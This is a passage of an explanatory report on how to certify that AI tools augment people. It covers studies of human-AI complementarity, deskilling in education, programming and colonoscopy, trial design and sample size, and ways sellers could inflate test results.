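On the forecasting questions mentioned earlier, people's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with those of OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, compared with 0.22 for forecasts of social-science experiment results. Some of the 0.96 may come from events that nobody could have foreseen, which would put both forecasts off in the same direction. Telling the model to take a contrarian view reduced the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, respectively. With that instruction, the combined forecast of the social-science results had about 6% less squared error than the best use of the human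 forecasts alone. The correlation depends on both the AI and the people it is compared with, so a developer that tested its AI against novices could not assume the same correlation with experts.

### Measuring people's responses once and reusing them

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way for a certifier to run fewer experiments when the gain depends on the combination of users and AI. They measure one curve, *V*(*x*), the probability that people decide a yes-or-no case correctly after seeing the AI's estimate, *x*, of the chance of "yes". Economists call this curve a sufficient statistic because it makes other information about how people respond, including their biases and effort, unnecessary.

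To estimate the curve, the researchers had 1,501 people judge whether statements were true while seeing a calibrated probability from GPT-4o. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they improved on the AI. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

Averaging the curve *V*(*x*) over the probabilities an AI gives, weighted by how often it gives each one, predicts how well people will do with that AI. Replacing the curve with the AI's own accuracy wherever the AI does better alone predicts the effect of partly automating the work. Agarwal and his co-authors tested five arrangements on new participants, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement, which reached 74.9% accuracy, let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest. Hiding the AI's probability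 from people on their share of the statements made almost no difference.

The method did worst at predicting the augmentation gain, which is the figure an augmentation certificate would report. It predicted that people would be 6.2 points more accurate with the AI than without it, but the measured gain was 3.5 points. This was partly because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people, so people without the AI did better than predicted.

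An August 2026 revision reuses the curve, measured in 2024, to predict the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol and giving it web access:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People with the AI on every statement | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mix of automation and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

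On these figures, people with the AI perform slightly better than the AI alone before the upgrade and clearly worse after it, while the benefit of keeping people in the best mix falls from 2.4 points to 0.3. Predicting the upgrade's effect required no new experiment with people, so nobody checked the prediction against people using the newer model.

All of this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI gives them, not on its wording or which AI it comes from. Agarwal and colleagues note that this assumption typically fails when the person and the AI share information. Suppose an examiner and a program have exactly the same information. If the program gives a claim 50% because that information doesn't show whether the claim is valid, the examiner can only guess and will be right 50% of the time. If the program gives 50% because it reports the average for a group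 of claims, half certainly valid and half certainly not, the examiner already knows which are which and will be right 100% of the time.

In the fact-checking experiment, people's judgments and the AI's were only weakly correlated (0.13 to 0.20) once the truth of the statement was taken into account, which may be why the predictions worked. The curve is also specific to the people it was measured on. These participants erred mainly by overrating their own information, whereas an earlier study found that professional radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's. An insurer could measure the curve on its own examiners and ask each developer how its program's probabilities are distributed across the insurer's past claims. But the examiners and the program read the same files, so their judgments may be more strongly correlated than those in the experiment. The insurer should therefore test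 the prediction on at least one real change of model before relying on it for the next change.

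## Whether users keep their skills

The gains described so far belong to people who had the AI in front of them. An insurer also needs to know what its examiners can do without the claims program, because they have to notice when it is wrong and decide claims themselves when it is down. Skill preservation means that users' unassisted performance is no worse after a period with the AI than after an equal period without it. To measure it, a tester takes two groups of similar people, lets only one group work with the AI, and then tests both groups without it:

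skill effect = unassisted score of the AI group − unassisted score of the comparison group

Users have kept their skill if the effect is zero or positive.

### Why users' own before-and-after scores mislead

Suppose examiners decide 80 of 100 test claims correctly on their own, work with the program for a year, and then decide 83 correctly on their own. If similar examiners who spent the year without the program went from 80 to 87, the skill effect is −4, because the program's users gained less from the year's experience. The developer could still advertise the users' rise from 80 to 83 as an improvement. The opposite mistake is also possible. If claims in general become harder during the year, users might fall from 80 to 76 and appear to have lost skill, even though examiners without the program fell further, from 80 to 75.

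The logic-puzzle experiment described earlier shows the first pattern. Participants who asked the AI for help still improved between the first phase and the last, ending at 3.42 correct items a minute. Wu and colleagues found that those who never asked improved more, ending at 3.86.

A comparison group stops being useful if the people who leave it make it no longer comparable. In the fractions experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, the experimenters excluded people who could not solve basic problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by submitting the AI's answers. The comparison group therefore probably lost more of its weakest members, which would exaggerate the harm from the AI, as the paper acknowledges. An insurer would have the same problem if struggling examiners resigned only from the office without the program.

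Testers also have to decide whether to compare examiners with and without the program over equal time or over equal numbers of claims. Examiners with the program may close more claims in a year, and only a comparison over equal time counts that extra experience in the program's favour. Equal time is the better basis for a certificate because the result of a year's work affects both employers and workers, but testers should also report the number of claims.

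### Loss, failure to learn and reallocation

An experienced examiner can lose a skill, which is usually called deskilling. A new examiner can fail to acquire it, which The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls never-skilling. Either can also practise one skill less and another more. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in a letter to a medical journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

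Skill loss, reduced learning and reallocation to new skills need different tests. For experienced staff, the tester needs a score from before the AI arrived to know how much skill they had to lose. Novices start near zero, so their scores can hardly fall, and only a comparison group can show whether they learned less than they would have without the AI. To detect reallocation, the tester has to measure the new skill as well as the old one.

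### Two interfaces to one model

The school mathematics experiment from the start of this report is the clearest case of an interface changing what people learn. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran it with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem resembled one they had just practised.

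The experimenters assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints and withheld the answer. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives these results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Practice, with any AI | Exam, without AI |
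|---|---|---|
| No AI (average score) | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base (difference from no AI) | +0.137 | −0.054 |
| GPT Tutor (difference from no AI) | +0.361 | −0.004 |

Students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower in the exam than those who had practised without AI. The difference between the last two rows can be attributed to the interface, because the experimenters decided which classes got which interface and both used the same model. Labelling GPT-4 itself as augmenting or not augmenting students would therefore have been wrong for one of the two interfaces.

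It is less clear which part of the interface mattered. GPT Tutor's hidden instructions also included the correct solutions and students' common mistakes, whereas GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Students might have done badly because GPT Base taught them errors. If so, they should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base most often got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of this for logical errors, which were by far the most common kind, and only a weak sign for arithmetic errors. They also found that students' most common message was "What is the answer?" and concluded that students used GPT Base as a crutch. A version that gave correct answers outright would have tested this better. Current models would get most of these problems right, which makes misleading answers less of a concern but asking for answers more tempting.

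The students misjudged how the tools affected their learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. User satisfaction surveys therefore can't replace a skill test. The exam came straight after practice, so it measured what students learned in one session, not whether they lost a skill over months.

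### Learning for speed and learning for marks

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test with 52 programmers. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 17% lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and was not clearly faster at the tasks.

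The gap was widest on debugging. A typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks, while a typical programmer with it ran into only one, so those who used the assistant got less practice at debugging.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and participants who used the assistant scored lower than those who didn't at every level of experience. Yet Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, describes the participants as mostly junior, and The Next Web presents the result as a warning about junior staff. The experiment shows people failing to learn a new tool, which does not establish that beginners who use AI never become competent programmers.

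Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
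| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The experiment establishes the average effect of access to this assistant under these instructions. The table also suggests that how people use an assistant matters more than whether they have one, but the evidence for this is weaker. The programmers chose how to use it, and someone who wants to understand a tool will probably ask better questions and also learn more without AI. The 86% comes from only two people.

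A larger experiment found that access to AI helped. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students in randomly chosen sessions could use AI. Immediately afterwards, on a test without AI, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, and graders also preferred the new essays these students wrote without AI.

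Both experiments had the same time limit and offered a GPT-4o chatbot that could do the entire task. But Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, while Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main job was to learn and linked their pay to their performance. That may be why the students most often asked for explanations. The experiments also differed in subject, and a test of facts about carbon capture may be easier to prepare for with a chatbot than a test of debugging. The incentives are only one possible explanation, but they are important for the insurer because an examiner with 300 claims a day works under much the same instructions as the programmers.

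Contractor and Reyes likewise found that the benefit depended on how students used the AI. Students who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day but had no advantage a week later. They were only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, and they too had chosen how to use it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that trials which randomise the interface do not randomise how people think while using it, so changes in thinking are a plausible but not established cause of the results. Developers can still influence how people use an AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people handed less of their thinking to an AI when feedback helped them regulate their use of it. In another trial, with 968 people, an AI coached participants in empathic communication while they did the skill-building practice themselves, and they improved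 by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

Other experiments from 2026 give mixed results. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that using AI did not harm people's later work without it, and modestly helped less educated participants. But the follow-up came immediately and concerned the same problem, so people may have remembered an answer without learning how to find one. The paper avoids the word "learning" for this reason. According to Contractor and Reyes, an experiment by Autor and colleagues found that a drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may know enough to learn from a good draft, though this would need a separate test.

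### Experienced doctors

None of those experiments could show the loss of a skill built up over decades. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), whose study van de Sande's letter answers, followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. Before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed with the AI off.

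The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is too large to dismiss as chance, but something other than the AI may have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and their patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients. They also did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and they had no comparison group of doctors who had never used the AI.

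Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI had made the doctors worse at working without it, and that later comparisons therefore overstate its benefit. A change in patients would explain the figures more simply, because it would lower detection both with and without the AI. If the doctors did lose skill, though, the augmentation gain is also a less reliable measure. A tester in 2022 would have recorded a gain of 2.9 percentage points, even though the centres were finding adenomas in a smaller share of patients with the AI than they once had without it.

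*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists another criticism, that the number of advanced adenomas found did not fall, which would be odd if doctors had lost skill. This criticism is weaker than it sounds because the doctors found only about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, and the confidence interval included changes of roughly half in either direction. The total number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, in line with the main result, although that fall could be due to chance.

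A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a different AI. The trial counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
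|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the before-and-after comparison is consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is still possible. The AI had not helped these doctors, so they may have had little reason to depend on it.

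The inexperienced group's result is harder to interpret. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, the group's rate was about the same after the AI as before. They did not adjust for differences in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences are associated with finding more polyps. The last phase also came on average 17 months after the first, and one might expect trainees to improve in that time. Without a comparison group of trainees who worked without the AI, nobody can tell whether the AI kept these trainees from learning or they had already plateaued. Pedersen and colleagues recognise this problem and note that it also affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* described as reassuring.

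The Polish doctors were also still using the AI on other days when their unassisted work was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the AI may weaken unassisted work only while people are still using it. If so, an insurer worried about a one-day outage would need to test people who still use the AI on other days, while one planning to cancel its contract would need to test them after they have stopped.

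*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own, but it compared only six people, retrospectively. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Researchers have not yet shown that AI causes experts in medicine to lose skills, though the concern is reasonable.

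### Which skills are worth keeping

People have given up many skills without regretting it. Few adults do long division as readily as their grandparents did, but calculators have left them better off. A speaker quoted by The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, said that machines have deskilled us in thousands of small ways and that "mostly, we have benefited as a society", but that no earlier machine could deskill our attention, creativity and reason.

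Van de Sande and colleagues apply the argument to colonoscopy. If the AI reliably spots growths, doctors can put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the bowel's blind spots and deciding which growths matter. Their letter claims that the Polish study shows this shift already happening. But the study measured only detection, so it contains no evidence that doctors improved at anything else. In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors with an AI moved their eyes less across the bowel wall and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. Those doctors seem to have been waiting for the AI rather than using their attention better.

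The comparison with calculators works when a machine almost never errs, or when someone else will catch its errors. But the insurer employs examiners partly to catch the program's errors. In the earlier example of 100 claims, the program alone scored 85, and the examiner raised the score to 88 by overruling it rightly six times and wrongly three times. If the examiner lost skill and caught only three errors, while still wrongly overruling the program three times, the score would fall back to 85 and the insurer would be paying for a review that didn't improve it.

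Shen and Tamkin used the same reasoning to design their quiz. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to supervise AI-written code. They didn't test writing code, partly because remembering exact syntax matters less when an AI can supply it. The largest loss they found was therefore in a skill participants would still need.

Users may also need to keep a skill so they can take over from the AI, but how much this matters varies. Suppose the claims program is down for five of 250 working days a year, and examiners' unassisted score has fallen from 80 to 70. Averaged over the year, the insurer loses 0.2 correct decisions per 100 claims because of the decline, compared with a gain of 8 on every day the program works. Most claims could also wait until the next day. If outages were the only concern, the insurer could reasonably let the skill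 decline.

Pilots must be able to take over immediately when autopilot fails. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely without it. Van de Sande and colleagues cite autopilot, along with calculators, as a technology that people have learned to trust, but the regulator decided that pilots still needed to practice flying manually. The letter acknowledges that reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

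Examiners may also want to keep skills that their employer no longer needs, because another employer might pay for them. An insurer and a union could therefore agree on all the evidence and still want different skills on the list.

### What a skill test in a certificate would need

A certificate has to list the skills it covers. For the claims examiners, these might be finding the relevant policy clause, recognising an implausible invoice and deciding a whole claim from the file. The list could leave out adding up repair costs. It should also include noticing the program's wrong recommendations. The tester can measure this only with the program switched on, using some cases that the program gets wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, since a doctor could do well on one and badly on the other.

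The certificate should also state the period it covers. The students and programmers worked with AI for at most a few hours, and the Polish doctors for about three months. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cautions that results like these do not establish a lasting loss of skill. A short test also can't show that users will keep their skills long term, so a six-month test supports a claim about six months only. If examiners worked one day a week without the program during the test, the certificate should make that a condition, because that practice may have preserved their skill.

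In the retest, both groups should decide new claims of equal difficulty without the program. The certificate should record whether the retest took place during regular use of the program or weeks after its removal, because the effect may fade. Someone also has to supervise the retest, since 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot used it anyway.

Finally, the parties have to agree on a tolerated loss before the test, because no experiment can prove that an effect is exactly zero. If they call the largest acceptable loss δ, the system passes when

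lower end of the confidence interval for the skill effect > −δ

This rule is stricter than requiring no statistically significant loss, which a small enough trial could nearly always satisfy. For example, GPT Tutor's estimated effect on the exam was −0.004, with a standard error of 0.013 and a confidence interval from about −0.029 to +0.021. That interval rules out a loss of 0.032 (10% of the comparison group's score) but not a loss of 0.016 (5%), so GPT Tutor passes if the tolerated loss is 10% and fails if it is 5%.

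## How to test an augmentation claim, and how a test can be gamed

Most AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare systems, score an AI working alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that researchers should more often use "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve the task together. They expect these to steer developers towards systems that help people instead of replacing them. A certifier needs such tests whether or not that prediction is right, because a benchmark without people cannot show that people do better with the AI.

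### Two proposals

A centaur evaluation has to specify who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how the tester scores the result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page, also treats human time as an input:

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

*Y* is the score, *K* is the AI's computing budget and *L* is the number of minutes the person spends. Setting *K* to zero gives the score of the person alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the score of the AI alone. In the two insurance offices from the start of this report, *L* is 16 minutes a claim in one and about 1.6 in the other, so a score from the first office is weak evidence about the second. A tester can also vary *L* to measure what the person's time adds. If examiners with the claims program score 88 whether they have eight minutes or 16, the extra eight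 minutes don't improve accuracy. The Stanford group is still preparing its own evaluations.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, propose three tiers of testing:

1. Standalone tests of the AI, which are fast and cheap, to screen for basic ability.
2. Tests with simulated users, to compare designs quickly during development.
3. Tests with real participants, which are slower and more expensive, for systems close to deployment.

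A proposed first trial would use real problems that users have reported in open-source software. It would compare a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, and a person and an AI taking turns, for example with the AI drafting and the person editing later. The testers would record how many problems each arrangement solved, how good the code was, how long it took, and how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI. Participants would also solve a separate set of problems without AI before and after the session.

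This design would fill the largest gap in the existing experiments, most of which never score the AI alone. If the people who worked alone took the same before-and-after test, the design would also give an initial measure of the effect on skill, though not of any loss over months.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that examiners really get 88% of claims right with the claims program and 85% with a rival program. A trial that is too small will often miss the difference. The usual formula for the number of decisions needed in each group is

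*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With success rates of 0.88 and 0.85, each group needs about 2,030 decisions.

The formula assumes that every decision is independent, as if a different examiner made each one. In practice one examiner decides many claims, and a good examiner's decisions tend to be good together. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. If each person decides *m* claims, the number of decisions has to grow by a factor of

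1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If each examiner decides 50 claims and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so each group needs about 7,000 decisions from 140 examiners. A ρ of 0.05 is not extreme, because with an average success rate of 88%, it means examiners' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

Giving each examiner more claims does little to reduce the size of the trial. With 500 claims each, the trial would still need about 106 people per group, and no number of claims would bring that figure below about 100.

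The size also depends on which gain the tester wants to detect. The last column uses the stricter threshold of *p* < 0.005, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends for new claims about AI's effects.

| Comparison | People per group at *p* < 0.05 | People per group at *p* < 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% with the program, 85% with a rival program | About 140 | About 240 |
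| 88% with the program, 85% for the program alone | About 65, in one group only | About 110, in one group only |
| 88% with the program, 80% without it | About 25 | About 40 |

The second comparison needs fewer people because the program can decide thousands of past claims by itself, so the tester can measure its solo score almost exactly. The third needs fewer still because the difference is larger.

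Existing trials are often too small for the first comparison. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run "human uplift studies", which measure how much access to AI changes people's performance, usually by giving access to a random half of the participants. The median study had 110 participants in total. That would be enough to detect an 8-point gain for the claims program, but not a 3-point difference between two products.

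*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, rather than aim for statistical power, because regulators do not currently use these studies to make yes-or-no decisions. That reason does not apply to certification, which is a yes-or-no decision. Detailed observation is still useful because it may explain why a program helped in one office and would fail in another.

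### Cost, variability and simulated users

Researchers leave people out of benchmarks mainly because including them is slow and expensive. At 16 minutes a claim, 7,000 claims take about 1,870 hours. METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, paid programmers $50 an hour in a trial. At that rate, each group of 140 examiners would cost about $93,000, not counting the cost of recruiting them and checking their decisions.

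Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can share testing platforms, hire participants through crowdsourcing, and reserve full trials for systems close to deployment. The last suggestion is the most useful to a certifier, because a developer could afford a trial for a major product but not for every monthly update. Crowdsourcing is less promising when the claim concerns experienced workers. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students instead, because lawyers' time was too expensive.

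Another interviewee suggested using the staggered rollouts that companies carry out anyway. An insurer that cannot install the program everywhere at once could choose at random which offices get it first, then compare them with the offices still waiting. This uses real examiners and real claims at little extra cost. The insurer would need many offices, though, because examiners in the same office share managers and habits.

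People also differ in skill, motivation and strategy, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues answer that researchers who study people have long dealt with this by using large enough samples, following a fixed procedure and testing each person under more than one condition. If each examiner decides some claims with the program and others without it, differences in general ability largely cancel out. Kulveit and colleagues single out people's skill at working with AI as something testers need to measure first. A certificate should also report some of this variability, because a buyer should know if the program helps half the examiners and harms the rest.

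Simulated users would avoid both problems if they behaved like real ones. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop them, but acknowledge that simulations based on language models probably underrepresent people's biases, fatigue, emotions and diversity. They therefore recommend simulations for early screening, not as a substitute for people. Paskov and colleagues similarly report that AI agents could try out a planned experiment cheaply and reveal badly designed tasks before participants arrive.

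*InterviewPlayground* (2026) shows what it takes to check a simulation. Its developers built simulated participants for testing AI systems that conduct research interviews. After finalizing the design, they ran the same five AI interviewers on the same three topics with 450 real people and compared the results with the simulation's. An equivalent check for the claims program would need real examiners working with several programs, so the simulation would save money only on later tests.

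Augmentation claims are harder to test by simulation because a simulated examiner built from a language model may make many of the same mistakes as the program under test. The simulation would then understate what a real examiner could correct.

### What goes wrong in randomised trials

Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems with using randomised trials to measure the effects of language models. Most are familiar from other fields, but one that they consider specific to these models is that the product can change during the trial without anyone telling the researchers. While planning a cybersecurity trial, one interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name was the same. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups can remain fair, but the trial measures a changing product. If it reaches some participants before others,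 people in the same group are using different versions.

Another problem is that people in the group without AI may secretly use a chatbot, which makes the AI under test look less useful. If a quarter of them used one as good as the AI under test, a true gain of 8 points would appear as 6. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops to prevent this, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that people admit to cheating and the researchers can allow for it.

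Participants also know whether they have an AI, unlike patients who might be taking a placebo, so their expectations may change how hard they work. Testers can at least hide from graders which group made each decision.

METR's experience suggests that trials of this kind are becoming harder to run. In early 2025, experienced open-source programmers in its first trial took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. A second trial began that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. With AI, returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

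METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI. The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably made people choosier.)

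METR is considering giving everyone fixed tasks, which would stop participants from withholding the ones they least want to do without AI. People who refuse to take part would still be missing. An insurer could require its examiners to participate, but after a few years of using the program, the insurer might have none left who normally work without it.

### CentaurEval

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran a centaur evaluation in *CentaurEval*. They recruited 45 computing students and recent graduates, divided equally among software development, machine learning and data science. Each person attempted two programming tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The same AI attempted 450 tasks by itself. It then tried again with a researcher who fixed procedural faults, such as a missing software library, but did not help it reason.

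| | Tasks solved, all participants | Tasks solved, software development |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| AI alone | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| AI alone, with procedural faults fixed | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Person with the AI | 31.1% | 30.0% |

The overall gain of about 12 points over people alone is too large to dismiss as chance. The software development figures are much weaker evidence because they come from only 15 people, who each did two tasks per condition. They solved nine of 30 tasks with the AI and six without it.

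The AI scored near zero mostly because of how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a type of task only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most one of 20 versions and two other leading models each solved at most one of ten. They also made the descriptions wordier so that language models would struggle to follow them. One of the easy tasks was to count the numbers up to a given limit that read the same forwards and backwards in binary. To make the tasks hard for people working alone, they added tedious coding and set a 60-minute limit.

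This selection makes complementarity much easier to achieve, because the AI is never the stronger of the two. The complementarity gain then equals the augmentation gain. On tasks that the AI could solve half the time, a score of 31% would have been a clear failure. The selection does not fully explain the result, because people could still have done no better with the AI than without it. Luo and colleagues were also open about the selection, since they wanted tasks that required collaboration. But an employer cannot use the scores to judge how much people add to ordinary programming work, where many tasks don't require collaboration.

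The result will also soon be out of date. The study used the models available in Copilot in July 2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the need for collaboration is "model-relative", since better models may solve some of the tasks alone. Running a new model on the 450 tasks costs little, so anyone who cites the human results could first check whether the tasks still need a human.

### How a seller could pass without merit

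A seller can inflate the augmentation gain by testing the program on people who do badly without it. In the earlier example of an office where half the examiners score 70 alone and the rest 90, a test on the weaker half would show a gain of 15 points, although the gain across the office is only 7.5. The seller could also inflate the gain by taking away the comparison group's usual search tools. To prevent both, the certifier should draw examiners at random from the buyers' staff, report results separately by experience, and let the comparison group keep its normal tools, which the report should list.

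A seller who wants to advertise complementarity has a reason to make the AI look bad on its own. The letter-only test of GPT-4o described earlier had this effect. Another example is *UpBench* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025), a benchmark from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. *UpBench* gave AI agents 322 jobs that freelancers had done for clients. Expert freelancers graded the work and commented on what was wrong, and the agents could then revise jobs that had failed. With this help, the share of jobs completed rose by 11 to 14 percentage points, for instance from 40% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.

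The agents never got a second attempt without the freelancers' comments, so some of the improvement may have come from simply trying again, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge. In CentaurEval, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 0.7% with one attempt to 3.1% with ten, without any human help. The freelancers also used the same checklist to write their comments and to decide whether a job passed, so the agents learned exactly which items they had failed. Few office reviewers have a marking scheme to work from. Upwork has a commercial interest in showing that AI needs freelancers, though it disclosed the problem with second attempts itself.

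The remedy is to give the AI the same information, tools and number of attempts when it works alone as when it works with a person. The certifier could also invite an outside team to get the highest solo score it can from the AI, since the seller has little reason to try.

The choice of tasks can matter even more than the choice of people. On the 100 insurance claims from earlier, the examiner's score rose from 80 to 88 with the program. If the test contained only the 15 claims that the program got right and the examiner got wrong, the examiner would score 0 alone and 12 with the program, a gain of 80 percentage points. A seller usually can't pick claims that precisely, but it can choose a type of claim where this pattern is common. It can also choose a flattering measure, such as the number of claims closed instead of the number decided correctly. The certifier should fix the measure in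 advance, draw claims at random from a buyer's recent files, and keep them secret until the developer has submitted the final version, so that nobody can tune the program to the test.

Practice can also make test users unrepresentative. CentaurEval required participants to use AI coding assistants at least three times a week and checked their ability before accepting them. That is reasonable for research, but a seller could screen the same way to find people who gain far more from its product than most customers would. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from generative AI, yet succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. The certifier should recruit the participants itself and give them only the training that comes with the product. The people working without the AI need as much practice on the task, or the training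 could account for the gain.

A short test can end before any loss of skill appears, or while people are still checking a new program unusually carefully. The certifier can require the test to last as long as the period the claim covers and to end with a retest of unassisted skill. The drawback is that models change quickly. Four new leading models came out while another METR (2026) team was running a trial on biology tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the tester keep one version of the program available for the whole trial, but the developer may be selling a different version by the time the result arrives.

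A seller could also run an honest trial many times and publish only the best result. If a program has no effect and the seller measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significantly better with the program is about 40% at the usual threshold and about 5% at the stricter one. Under the guidelines, researchers should register their outcomes and analysis before collecting data, and an independent party should confirm that they kept to the plan. The certifier should require the seller to register every trial of the product, including any the seller later abandons.

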